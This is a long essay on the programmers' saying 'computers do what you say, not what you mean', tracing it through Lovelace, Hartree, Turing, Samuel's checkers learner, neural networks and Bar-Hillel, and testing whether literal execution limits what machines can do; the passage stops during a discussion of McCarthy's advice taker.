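# "Computers do what you say, not what you mean": whether literal instruction-following limits what machines can do

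## What the saying means and where it comes from

"Computers do what you say, not what you mean" is a saying among programmers. It describes the familiar experience of a computer following instructions exactly and producing the wrong result because the instructions didn't match what the person wanted. Programmers repeat it as a joke and as a warning to beginners. Some people also take it as a claim about the limits of machines. They argue that if a computer needs a person to supply every detail, it will fail wherever one is left out, so computers will never do much on their own.

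Strictly, "do what you say" is only about which operations a machine executes. But it can easily be heard as also settling what the machine can infer about the wishes of the person instructing it, what objective its behaviour pursues, and what people let it do without checking, which is probably why the saying seems to prove so much.

### Programs, instructions and literal execution

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. Each instruction stands for a small operation, such as adding two numbers, copying a value to a place in memory, or comparing two values and jumping to a different point in the list if they are equal. Most programmers today write in languages much closer to English or algebra, and another program translates their text into these small operations by fixed rules.

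The physicist Douglas Hartree described how computers follow instructions in a lecture printed in CSIRO's *Proceedings of Conference on Automatic Computing Machines* (1952). He called a calculating machine "automatic" if it carries out a whole calculation "without further attention on the part of the operator" once someone has supplied the operating instructions in a definite order. He called it "general-purpose" if it needs only a new set of instructions to switch from tabulating prime numbers to solving simultaneous equations. The newest machines could even alter their own instructions during a calculation, because they stored instructions in the same form as numbers. Hartree thought this marked a new stage in the history of computing, but he added that the machine must have instructions for making the alterations.

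Literal execution means carrying out exactly the operations an instruction specifies, without adjusting for what the person giving it wanted. The intended meaning of an instruction is what that person wants done, including anything they left unsaid. Literal execution usually does what the person intended, and the saying refers to the cases where it doesn't.

### A rule that rewards the wrong customers

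Here is an invented case. A shop manager wants to reward reliable customers, and asks a programmer to raise the credit limit of every customer who never paid late last year. The programmer writes four steps:

1. Take the next customer on the list.
2. Count that customer's late payments last year.
3. If the count is zero, raise the credit limit.
4. Go back to step 1 until the list runs out.

The shop has five customers, and two of them bought nothing all year.

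| Customer | Purchases last year | Late payments | What the program does | What the manager wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 14 | 0 | raises the limit | raise it |
| Beth | 6 | 2 | leaves it alone | leave it alone |
| Carlos | 0 | 0 | raises the limit | leave it alone |
| Dana | 3 | 0 | raises the limit | raise it |
| Emil | 0 | 0 | raises the limit | leave it alone |

Four customers get a higher limit, though the manager had only two of them in mind. The program didn't malfunction, because Carlos and Emil have no late payments, having never had anything to pay. Logicians call a statement like "Carlos paid all his bills on time" vacuously true when Carlos had no bills. In ordinary speech, "never paid late" suggests that there were some payments. A clerk working through the list by hand would probably have understood it that way, or asked, but the program has no step for asking.

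The rule could also require at least one purchase before raising the limit, but a customer who bought a single pencil would still qualify, as would one whose only purchase was a large one on 30 December with the bill due in January. Each fix depends on a person thinking of the case first.

The misunderstanding happened between two people, though, before the computer was involved. The manager gave an underspecified instruction, meaning one that leaves out information needed to carry it out as intended. The programmer, who speaks the manager's language, took the words literally and passed them on.

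Real cases can be expensive. In 1962, NASA lost Mariner 1, a probe bound for Venus, and a missing bar in the guidance software contributed, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The ground computer needed averaged data to combine readings from two radar systems. One radar failed during the launch, which the rocket could have survived. But without the bar, the computer processed the remaining data incorrectly, registered erratic motion where there was none, and sent corrections that made the rocket move erratically. A safety officer destroyed it about four and a half minutes into the flight. Everyone involved knew what the software was for, but the computer executed the version without the bar.

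### Lovelace on originality

People usually trace the idea back to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published an English translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, with long notes of her own. The engine was a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but did not complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, a program on punched cards would have controlled the engine, and its next action could have depended on the results of earlier ones.

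The famous lines come from Note G, the last of Lovelace's (1843) *Notes by the Translator*. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything. It can do whatever we know how ..." The emphasis falls on our knowing how. In her view, the engine could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

Lovelace's claim in Note G is about originality. She did not complain there that the engine would misunderstand people, which is a separate defect. A machine could understand exactly what its owner wants and never have an idea of its own, or it could produce surprising theorems while misreading every request. People who quote Note G in support of the modern saying are using a sentence about originality to make a point about misunderstanding.

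She also meant the passage to correct both overrating and undervaluing the engine, and Note G opens with a warning that people first overrate a remarkable new thing, then undervalue it when they find they have gone too far. "Whatever we know how to order" includes a great deal. Elsewhere in the notes she supposed that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of music, if somebody could express the relations between pitched sounds in a suitable form. The engine could also solve a problem without anyone having worked out a formula beforehand, as long as someone knew the series of operations. In one of her examples, eliminating the unknowns from ten simultaneous equations takes 330 operations of a few kinds, and she reduced the cards needed from 330 to three by having the engine reuse them.

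Lovelace's Note A is less famous but closer to the modern programmer's complaint, because it describes a faultless machine given faulty instructions. Responding to a possible objection that preparing the cards is itself a source of error, she conceded that even if the mechanism is unerring, "the cards may give it wrong orders". She thought the danger was smaller than with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, whose operators had to supply numbers that people had already calculated by hand.

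### Hartree and the "electronic brain"

The idea in the first half of the saying was in print by 1946. Newspapers were by then calling the new machines "electronic brains", and Hartree objected in a letter published in *The Times* on 7 November that year. He wrote that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", and that the instructions come from their human operators (quoted in Gonçalves, 2024, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*).

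Hartree made the argument at more length in his 1949 book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. The quotation site Quotewise reproduces the passage, although it files Hartree's words under Lovelace's name. Hartree wrote that the phrase "electronic brain" would suggest to a layman that the equipment could think for itself, which it could not do. The designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand, and "all the machine can do is to follow these instructions exactly". He held that this was true even where the instructions involved the faculty of "judgment" (his quotation marks). He discovered only after protesting in public that Lovelace had made the point a century earlier, and he then quoted her in support.

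So Hartree arrived at the idea himself, rather than inheriting it from Lovelace, and then cited her in support. According to Gonçalves, he seems to have been the first computer pioneer of the twentieth century to acknowledge her work. Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* describes a dispute between Hartree and Alan Turing from 1946 to 1951, in which Hartree used Lovelace's notes to play down Turing's expectation that computers would rival people intellectually. Turing replied in 1950 that a machine might learn, which bears on the question of how much detail a machine needs.

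The later proverb grew out of Hartree's word "exactly." But he was still worried about the public's exaggerated idea of thinking machines, not about frustrated users who typed one thing and wanted another.

### From textbook to joke

Nett and Hetzler's 1959 textbook *An Introduction to Electronic Data Processing*, excerpted in History of Information's *Human Versus Machine Intelligence and Communication (1959)*, contains the whole idea of the saying, though not the slogan itself. Nett and Hetzler observed that a person usually fills the gaps in our instructions from past experience, so we seldom need to be detailed or literal, and we may have forgotten that we rely on this. A computer, however, "must be instructed at each and every step". They compared it to an army of tireless and loyal morons whose grasp of things is "entirely literal".

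The slogan itself has no known author. Its full two-part form has no firm first printing either, and the versions in circulation mostly come without a date or a source:

- A rhyme about hating "this damn machine" ends: "It never does what I want it to, but only what I tell it." ThosRTanner, in *An old rhyme about computers*, remembered meeting it in the early 1980s and guessed that it was older.
- *Good and bad news* (2015) credits Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", with a version in which the good news about computers is that they do what you tell them to do, and the bad news is the same sentence again. The post gives no source for the attribution.
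- Number ten in SQLServerCentral's *Murphy's Laws of Computing*, an anonymous list, has it that a program never fails to obey you, yet does "rarely what you want it to do".

Joke "laws" of this kind were already a genre by the 1970s. *Murphy's laws and corollaries* (Woods, 1979), a long collection that Don Woods last updated in August 1979 and that survives in a web version, includes the observation that "to really foul things up requires a computer". Such sayings can circulate in conversation for years before anyone prints them. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* traces that related proverb, about bad data producing bad results, to a news agency report of 1 April 1963, by which time computer operators had been using it for years. This saying probably spread in a similar way, which would make the search for a single author hopeless. The idea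 behind it is older than computers and appears in stories about genies and badly worded wishes.

### The hidden mind in the machine

The education researcher Roy Pea explained why programmers need to keep telling each other this. In *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, Pea (1986) argued that beginners from primary school through to college make certain persistent mistakes, whatever programming language they are learning. Programmers call an error in a program a "bug", and Pea applied the word to errors in beginners' understanding. He used students' mistakes to sort these bugs into three classes, called parallelism, intentionality and egocentrism.

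The credit-limit program can illustrate all of them, though these illustrations are not Pea's. Parallelism is the belief that all the lines of a program are active at once. A beginner might write the line "if the count is zero, raise the limit" above the line that does the counting, expecting the test to wait until the count is ready. The computer runs the test when it reaches that line, using whatever number it finds. Intentionality means crediting the program with a purpose and some foresight. A beginner might assume that a program meant to reward good payers will pass over Carlos and Emil. Egocentrism is the belief that the program contains more of the beginner's meaning than she wrote down. She might have it calculate the new limit but leave out the line that saves the number to the customer's record, because she assumes that calculating the limit implies saving it.

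Pea suggested that all of these errors come from a "superbug", a default strategy of supposing that "there is a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language" with the intelligence to interpret what the programmer wants. This explanation deserves somewhat less confidence than the errors themselves, which were observed. It is still plausible, because before they meet a computer, children have mostly given instructions to people, who do interpret what they are told.

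The saying corrects the superbug by telling beginners that there is no mind inside the computer. This was true of the languages Pea's students were using. But his study was about what novices believed, and it leaves open whether someone could build a machine with the powers they imagined.

### Advice to programmers and a theory of machines

People use the saying in two ways that need different kinds of support. As advice, it tells a programmer to write as though the computer will fill in nothing. A post on one of Microsoft's developer blogs, discussing the seventeenth proverb in Henry Ledgard's book *Programming Proverbs*, says, "The computer doesn't know what you mean, it only knows what you tell it." The examples include using parentheses when the order of evaluation in an expression matters, and not assuming that a variable, a named place for a value, starts out empty, since some languages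 clear it and some do not.

The blogger used to describe the computer as an annoying little sibling who takes everything literally and resolves every ambiguity the wrong way. The blogger concedes that this "may not be strictly true", but considers it a safer attitude than assuming that the computer knows what you want and wishes to help. Good safety advice often works this way. Treating every gun as loaded is an excellent rule even though most guns in cupboards are not loaded. The variables are a smaller example. Some languages supply the missing step because their designers foresaw that programmers would forget it, but programmers are still advised to act as if the language won't.

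Taken as a theory, the saying makes a claim about what computers can and cannot do, so it matters whether the claim is true. Hartree used it this way when he denied that the machines could think for themselves. Gregory Rawlins did too, in his book *Moths to the Flame*, to explain why software is unreliable. He argued that too many things interact in a complex system for any programmer to predict them all, and that computers can't help because they don't understand what we want. He added that we don't understand what we want either, which the saying leaves out. He also qualified the claim that computers can only do what we tell them with "so far", which limits it to the machines of the day and means a later machine could make it out of date. Programmers have tried for decades to build software that guesses at intentions, including a facility named "Do What I Mean".

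A programmer can follow the advice every day without believing the theory. The advice works well, but it is a mistake to cite its success as evidence for the theory.

### The argument in five steps

The theory matters most when people use it to predict how much machines will change the world. Some terms have to be defined before that prediction can be tested.

A machine is **effective** at a task if it reliably produces what the person who set the task wanted, under the conditions in which the task actually comes up. The credit-limit program is effective at applying its rule but not very effective at rewarding reliable customers.

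A machine acts **independently** when no person decides or approves its individual steps. It need not choose its own goals, and it may have an owner who switched it on and can switch it off. By this definition, Hartree's "automatic" calculators already acted independently for the length of a calculation. Defining "independent" as having purposes of one's own raises Lovelace's question about originality again, and would need a different argument.

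An **effect on society** is a change in the lives of people other than those operating the machine, for example in their work, their money, their safety or what they are able to do. It can be harmful or beneficial, and it counts even if nobody wanted it. The independent effect of machines is the part that comes from machines acting independently, rather than from people using them as tools and approving each move.

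The argument below uses those meanings. It is reconstructed from what people say when they invoke the proverb, and no author quoted above states all of it.

1. A computer does exactly what people tell it to do.
2. So people must tell it every detail.
3. Nobody can state every detail that acting in the open world requires.
4. So computers are effective only where people have spelled the task out.
5. So their independent effect on society stays small.

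Hartree asserted step 1 almost word for word, and Nett and Hetzler supplied step 2. Rawlins came close to step 3 when he said that no programmer can predict everything that might go wrong. The "open world" in step 3 means the world outside a fixed set of forms or a game board, where situations turn up that nobody listed in advance.

Each "so" depends on an unstated assumption. The move from step 1 to step 2 assumes that telling a computer what to do means telling it in detail. Yet Lovelace's three cards stood in for 330, and Hartree's newer machines followed instructions for changing their instructions. The move from step 3 to step 4 assumes that a machine can get a detail only if a person states it. That may have been a safe assumption about a payroll program in 1959, but whether it is safe in general depends on what machines can learn or infer.

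Step 5 depends on the assumption that a machine that is not effective has no large effects. If the shop had five million customers in the same proportions as the five in the table, the same four-line program would raise two million credit limits that the manager never meant to raise, without anyone approving any of them.

Machines that do only what people have spelled out might still matter a great deal if enough of the world's work can be spelled out. Nett and Hetzler thought it could. They described the computer as literal-minded and helpless without complete instructions, but concluded that employers' only excuse for giving people civilization's more repetitive tasks had been that nothing more efficient was available to do them.

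## Must a machine that follows instructions exactly be told every detail?

Step 2 (people must tell a computer every detail) does not follow from step 1 (a computer does exactly what people tell it to do), because people can tell a computer things in several forms, some of which leave out most of the details. The two steps sound so alike that it is easy to miss the inference between them.

### Five things "what you say" can mean

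The shop manager requested the credit-limit program in ordinary language. The programmer worked from a specification, which is a statement of what a program is supposed to do, not the steps by which it does it. Here the specification would be that after the run, every customer with no late payments has a higher limit and nobody else does. The programmer then wrote the program text, and a translating program turned it into machine operations. The manager could instead have asked for a system with an objective, meaning a quantity or condition that people build or train the system to achieve. For example, the objective "Get next year's unpaid bills as low as possible" leaves open which customers get more credit.

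A person might "say" any of these to a computer. In the shop's case, the program text and the machine operations matched the specification, but the specification didn't match the request. Making the program text or the machine operations more precise would not have kept Carlos and Emil off the list.

The levels also differ in how much a person has to write. The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey recalled in *System Analysis and Programming* (Scientific American, 1966) that a program of 5,000 instructions was considered large before programming languages arrived in the late 1950s. By 1966, one person could tackle programs about ten times larger. Strachey planned a checkers program by naming a few big operations, such as listing the legal moves from a position, and defining them in terms of one another. He thought that with a suitable language, the computer could do nearly all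 the work of turning such a plan into machine operations.

The person who writes the checkers program doesn't have to supply the details of translation, or even know them. Someone who believes step 2 can reply that other people gave those details to the translating program. They did, but only once, and without knowing that anyone would write a checkers program.

### When the instructions are right and the result is wrong

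The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith examined what can go wrong between these levels in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The paper is about program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Smith worried that people would trust automatic missile-launch systems because somebody had "proven" them correct.

A specification for milk deliveries might require one stop at every store and the shortest possible total drive. The program must set out the route turn by turn, which is harder. If that route misses a store, the program contains a coding error, because it doesn't meet the specification. A proof can rule out such errors, but it can't show that the specification was the right one.

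Smith gives an example of a wrong specification for a program that splits a number, C, into factors. It requires two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. Someone writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification because its writer forgot to exclude 1. Excluding 1 would still allow −1 and −14.

Programs can also fail in a way that better specifications of the same kind might not catch. Programmers write both the program and the specification in terms of a model, a simplified picture of the world that keeps some features and drops others. Some traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal can miss bicycles, which contain too little iron. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of incoming Soviet missiles because the rising moon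 was reflecting its radar signals. The designers had not included a rising moon in their model, so Smith saw no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have exposed the problem.

A proof of correctness, then, shows only that a program agrees with a specification, not that the model fits the world. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call such a result correctness, and preferred "relative consistency". He also asked whose intention a correct program is supposed to match. For example, the public wants peace, the president takes that to require a strong defence, and several offices further down a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four.

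This doesn't establish step 2, even though nobody had told the machine about the moon. The officers who assessed the alarm at Thule didn't rely on remembering the moon either. According to Smith, they considered that international tensions were fairly low, that the system was new, and that Khrushchev was in New York. Nobody had given them a complete list of false alarms, but they had other relevant information and could use it. Smith added that people also reason with partial models, and that a person with only seconds to decide would be in much the same trouble as the machine.

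### Sorting a list in three ways

A person can leave a lot out of the instructions they give a computer. Suppose someone wants a computer to sort the numbers 7, 2 and 5 into ascending order.

The usual way to make a computer sort a list of numbers is to give it the steps. The program goes along the list from the left, compares each number with its right-hand neighbour, and swaps them if the left one is larger. It repeats this sweep until one produces no swaps. The first sweep turns 7, 2, 5 into 2, 7, 5 and then into 2, 5, 7. The next sweep changes nothing, and the program stops. The programmer supplied the whole method but not the particular swaps, which depend on the list, so the same few lines will sort a million numbers.

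Alternatively, the programmer can describe the result, which must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the original list. (Without the second condition, an empty list would pass.) The description contains no steps, so the machine has to search for some. Suppose its only operation is to compare the numbers in two chosen places and swap them if they are in the wrong order. A list of three has three pairs of places. The machine can try every sequence of one, two or three such operations on all six possible orders of three different numbers. None of the 12 shorter sequences sorts all six orders, but six of the 27 sequences of three operations do. One of these, which the programmer never had to think of, works on the first and second places, then the second and third, then the first and second again.

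Blind search like this soon becomes impractical. With ten places, there are 45 pairs to choose from and about 185 million sequences of five operations, yet five operations are far too few to sort the list. Larger problems require a way to tell which possibilities look promising.

The programmer can also give examples. Suppose the programmer replaces only the sweeping program's test for when to swap. The program now multiplies the left number by one weight and the right number by another, adds the results, and swaps if the total is above zero. Both weights start at zero. After a mistake, the program corrects them by a fixed rule. If it should have swapped, it adds each number to its weight, and if it shouldn't have, it subtracts each number from its weight.

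The first example is 7, 2, with the label "swap". The total is zero, so the program doesn't swap, and the correction makes the weights 7 and 2. The next example is 3, 8, with the label "leave". The total is 7 × 3 + 2 × 8 = 37, so the program wrongly swaps, and the correction makes the weights 4 and −6. The program now handles both examples correctly, though nobody has told it that larger numbers go on the right.

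It hasn't quite learned that, either. Given 5, 4, it gets 4 × 5 − 6 × 4 = −4 and doesn't swap them. For positive numbers, it swaps only when the left number is more than one and a half times the right. More examples, especially of numbers close together, would push the weights towards being equal and opposite, which would give the correct rule.

| Form of the task | What the person supplied | What the machine supplied |
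|---|---|---|
| Steps | The test, the sweep and the point at which to stop | Execution |
| Property of the result | What counts as sorted, the permitted operation and a way to search | The sequence of operations |
| Examples | Labelled pairs, the sweep, the form of the test and a rule for correcting it | The weights, and so the test for when to swap |

The machine executed every operation literally in all three versions, so step 1 holds at the level of machine operations. Step 2 roughly fits the version with steps but not the other two. Search and learning are useful when nobody knows the steps, but it would be silly to use them to sort numbers, because those steps are so easy to write.

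### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing (1950) gave two replies to Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could do only what people know how to order it to perform. One was that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency," mostly because he worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

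This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that knowing the instructions means knowing the outcome, but it does little to weaken step 2, because a machine can surprise its programmer even when he spelled out every detail, as the factoring program did with 1 and 14.

Turing's reply about learning is stronger, and it began with an estimate of how much work it would take to tell a machine everything. He wanted a machine to do well in his imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He guessed that this would take no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

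Turing proposed a program simulating a child's mind, which people would then educate. Rewards would make the actions just before them more likely to recur, and punishments would make them less likely. But if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information reaching the pupil couldn't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language.

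Turing anticipated the objection that a machine with fixed rules can't change its rules. He answered that the fixed rules govern how the machine learns, while learning changes lesser rules that hold only temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In the sorting example, the machine changed its weights by following a fixed rule for correcting them.

Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. This made it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He acknowledged that he had little evidence. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox to count the experiment as a success.

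### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM reported a much fuller experiment in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He complained that programmers had to specify their methods "in minute and exact detail", which took time and money, and hoped that learning would eventually remove much of that work.

His program chose its moves by search. From the current position it worked out the legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own next moves and so on, usually at least three moves ahead and never more than twenty. It could rarely reach the end of the game this way, so it gave each position at the limit of its search a score:

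score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Each feature was a number measuring something about the board, such as which side could move more freely. The program then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply with the lowest score. Suppose one move allows replies scoring +7 and −3, and another allows replies scoring +2 and +1. The first move is worth −3 and the second +1, so the program plays the second.

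All this depends on good weights, and Samuel didn't know what they should be. He let the program adjust them while one player, Alpha, played against a copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during a game. At each turn the program compared Alpha's score for its previous position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in Alpha's favour probably needed more weight, and if it was lower, less. When Alpha won, the program copied its weights to Beta. After three losses, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring, in case it had got stuck.

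Samuel also gave the program a list of 38 features. It used 16 at a time, replacing those that proved unhelpful with others from the list. Samuel himself set the program to always count having more pieces than the opponent as good, calling this "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". He wrote that if having more pieces counted as bad instead, the program would learn to play better and better give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose. He also kept this feature fixed because a program that only had to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones could do so perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes.

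The program played extremely poorly in the first seven games of a 28-game test. By the third group of seven, some fairly good amateurs were calling it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. It still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. Its learning was also erratic, and features rose to the top of the list and fell away again. Even so, Samuel reported that a computer could learn to beat its programmer in eight or ten hours of play.

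The program's reputation then exceeded its ability. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* records that in 1962, after thousands of games against itself, the program beat Robert Nealey, a self-described checkers master. Nealey may not have been much of a master. The blog brainwagon, drawing on a book by the checkers programmer Jonathan Schaeffer, describes a virtually drawn game that Nealey lost with a terrible move. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work left the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers then largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

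The program faced a harder test in 1965, when it played the world champion, W. F. Hellman. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that Hellman won all four games played by mail and drew one hurried game across the board. Samuel conceded that the program still could not outplay the masters.

However, even a mediocre player refutes step 2. Samuel gave the program the rules of checkers, methods for searching and learning, and a list of features that might matter. The program found the weights for those features itself and played respectably with them.

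### "Nothing comes out which has not been put in"

Oddly, Samuel himself took the other side. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned in *Science* that learning machines might develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen. Samuel replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he added that any intentions a machine seems to show are its programmer's, or derive from them by rules the programmer specified. Two decades later, in draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still thought that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings.

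Samuel wrote the checkers program and still believed this, probably because he was using "put in" broadly. He put in the rules of the game, the learning procedure and the starting weights, and everything afterwards followed from these and from the opponents' moves. In the same sense, a mathematician who writes down some axioms has "put in" every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved yet. That may be a fair point against talk of genies, and Samuel's main concern was to deny that machines have a will. But it does not support step 2, because Samuel had put in the final weights only in the sense that they followed from what he wrote, and he could not have written them down himself.

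### What people write down when they train a neural network

In his 1959 paper, Samuel contrasted his method with what he called the "Neural-Net Approach", in which a randomly connected network would learn behaviour through rewards and punishments. He expected this approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but thought practical ones were a long way off. Neural networks are now the usual basis for AI systems, and their developers leave far more unstated than Samuel did in his checkers program.

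Suppose engineers want a network to read handwritten digits. They write down an architecture, the arrangement of the calculations. Typically, simple units are arranged in layers, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed formula to the next layer. The engineers collect data, here images of digits labeled with the right answers. They choose an objective, such as minimizing a number that measures the network's errors. They also specify a training procedure. The computer starts with random weights, runs some images through the network, and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats the last two steps many times.

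The engineers don't set the finished weights, called learned parameters, by hand. A small network may have thousands of them, and a large one has billions. A language model, which is a network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, gets its parameters in much the same way, usually with further training to follow instructions.

Throughout this process, the computer still multiplies and adds exactly as its program requires, and anyone with access can print out every parameter. But an engineer who wants to know why the network reads a 7 with a bar through it as a 7 will not find a line about bars in the program, because nobody wrote one. Samuel chose the features that his program weighed, whereas training forms most of the features in a digit-reading network.

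### Is training data a way of telling?

One could object that people did tell the network about barred sevens, by putting some in the training data. This is partly right, because what a machine learns has to come from somewhere, as Turing's remark about rewards and punishments implies. The labelled pairs in the sorting example did carry information about order, and if someone had reversed the labels, the same program would have started learning to sort the other way.

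But if giving examples counts as telling, then someone can tell a machine what to do without stating the details. The person who labelled 7, 2 and 3, 8 never had to state a rule for swapping. With handwriting, she might not be able to state a rule that works. When Alpha played Beta, the machine produced the examples itself by playing both sides.

Defenders of the rejoinder could stretch "telling" further, to cover those games and anything else that affects what a machine does. Smith described an industrial robot that uses cameras or force sensors to check whether its claw has met the part it was reaching for, and those readings would have to count too. Step 1 would then be true, but only because it would be true of any possible machine, and nearly true of people. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed that teaching had planted in him,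 but nobody concludes from this that teachers must tell their pupils everything.

If "telling" means stating instructions, as it ordinarily does, step 1 is still true of the machine's operations. But much of what a trained network does also depends on numbers that no person stated. So step 2 does not follow on either reading.

The rejoinder leaves a difficulty, because a machine that learns will still do something in the cases its examples did not settle, and it may be the wrong thing, as with 5, 4. Instead of stating every detail, people who train machines must choose examples and objectives and check the results, and it is often hard to know which example was missing.

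In some cases, though, stating every detail was never possible. Samuel consulted some of the best checkers players in the world in the hope of improving his list of features, and found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". But he did have records of good games. For each feature, he had the computer compare the move in the book with the other legal moves, counting how many the feature rated lower (L) and how many it rated higher (H). The feature's weight was then

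C = (L − H) / (L + H)

which is 1 if the feature always favours the book move and −1 if it never does. A feature that rated six alternatives lower and two higher would get (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The program that faced Hellman used weights calculated from about 150,000 positions. The masters had never stated those weights, and probably couldn't have if Samuel had asked.

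## What instructions leave unsaid, and why rule-based systems broke

The checkers masters couldn't put their rare skill into words, but people have the same trouble with skills that nearly everyone has. Suppose Nora asks a house guest to make her a cup of tea. Without being told, he boils water rather than milk, takes a cup from the cupboard rather than from somebody's hand, stops pouring before it overflows, and brings the tea to Nora. He also doesn't need to be told to wash a dirty cup if the only clean one is a christening present in a glass cabinet, or to abandon the tea if the kitchen is on fire.

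She could try to write it all down. "Use a clean cup" works until every cup is dirty, so she adds "or wash one". That works until the water is off, so she adds "or ask me if there's no water". But the guest shouldn't wake her up to ask, unless a pipe has burst. The exceptions have exceptions, and every new clause uses words that depend on the same kind of knowledge. To follow even "use a clean cup", the guest has to know that an old tea stain doesn't matter, but that a spotless cup that held bleach a minute ago isn't clean enough for tea.

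Step 3 of the argument, that nobody can state every detail that acting in the open world requires, therefore seems right even for making a cup of tea. It's less clear that this has anything to do with machines in particular, since Nora's guest managed well without the list.

### How people get by with incomplete instructions

People can leave so much out because they share assumptions about what needs saying. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, imagined hiring someone to build a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, a judge will let the customer refuse to pay, because the bird might escape. If the builder puts a top on and the customer refuses to pay the full price because the bird is a penguin, which the customer never mentioned, the judge will side with the builder. Everyone assumes that a bird can fly, so the customer has to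 speak up only when it can't.

Workers in a dispute with their employer sometimes exploit what instructions leave out by staging a work-to-rule, in which they obey the rulebook exactly and work slows or stops. Suppose a bus company's rules require drivers to report every defect and wait for a mechanic before leaving the depot. On a normal day, a driver with a torn seat cover sets off anyway and mentions it in the evening. During a work-to-rule, she and forty other drivers wait, and the morning buses don't run. The company had always relied on its drivers' unwritten knowledge of which defects could wait.

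The driver knows what the company wants and is following the rules literally on purpose. But her rulebook is as incomplete as any computer program, and nobody concludes from this that bus drivers can't do much.

### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that machines lacked this shared knowledge and had no prospect of getting it. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he made the case with a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

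"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. In Bar-Hillel's example, any competent reader of English takes it to mean the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

Many of Bar-Hillel's colleagues thought that a program could work out the meaning of a word from enough of the words around it. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested this in 1949, in a memorandum that did much to start research on machine translation. Bar-Hillel answered that the surrounding words are enough only for an intelligent reader, who already knows the rough sizes of writing pens, toy boxes and playpens, which the story doesn't mention. Nearby words can also mislead. A program that translates "pen" as the writing instrument whenever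 the sentence contains "inkstand" will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

When Bar-Hillel presented this argument, colleagues would ask why they couldn't just give the machine the missing knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and even that wouldn't hold everything people know. Anyone who knows there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer these facts rather than store them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

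The chairs are a slightly awkward example for him. They show that no list could contain everything a person knows, but also that it doesn't need to, because the rest follows from the number eight and some arithmetic. The remaining difficulty is knowing which inferences to draw and when.

Bar-Hillel granted that such sentences might not turn up for pages in a scientific article, and he recommended that a human editor correct the machine's output. That was sensible in 1960, but he was rash to claim that no imaginable program could interpret such a sentence correctly.

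### McCarthy's advice taker

McCarthy was already working on the kind of machine that Bar-Hillel dismissed. In his 1958 paper "Programs with Common Sense", he proposed a program, the advice taker, that would store facts about the world as sentences in formal logic and use them to deduce what to do. People could improve its behaviour by telling it more facts, without rewriting the program.

His example was a trip to the airport. The program's premises are that it is at its desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the county, that it can walk between places in the home, and that it can drive between places in the county. Its goal is to be at the airport, and it deduces that it should walk to the car.

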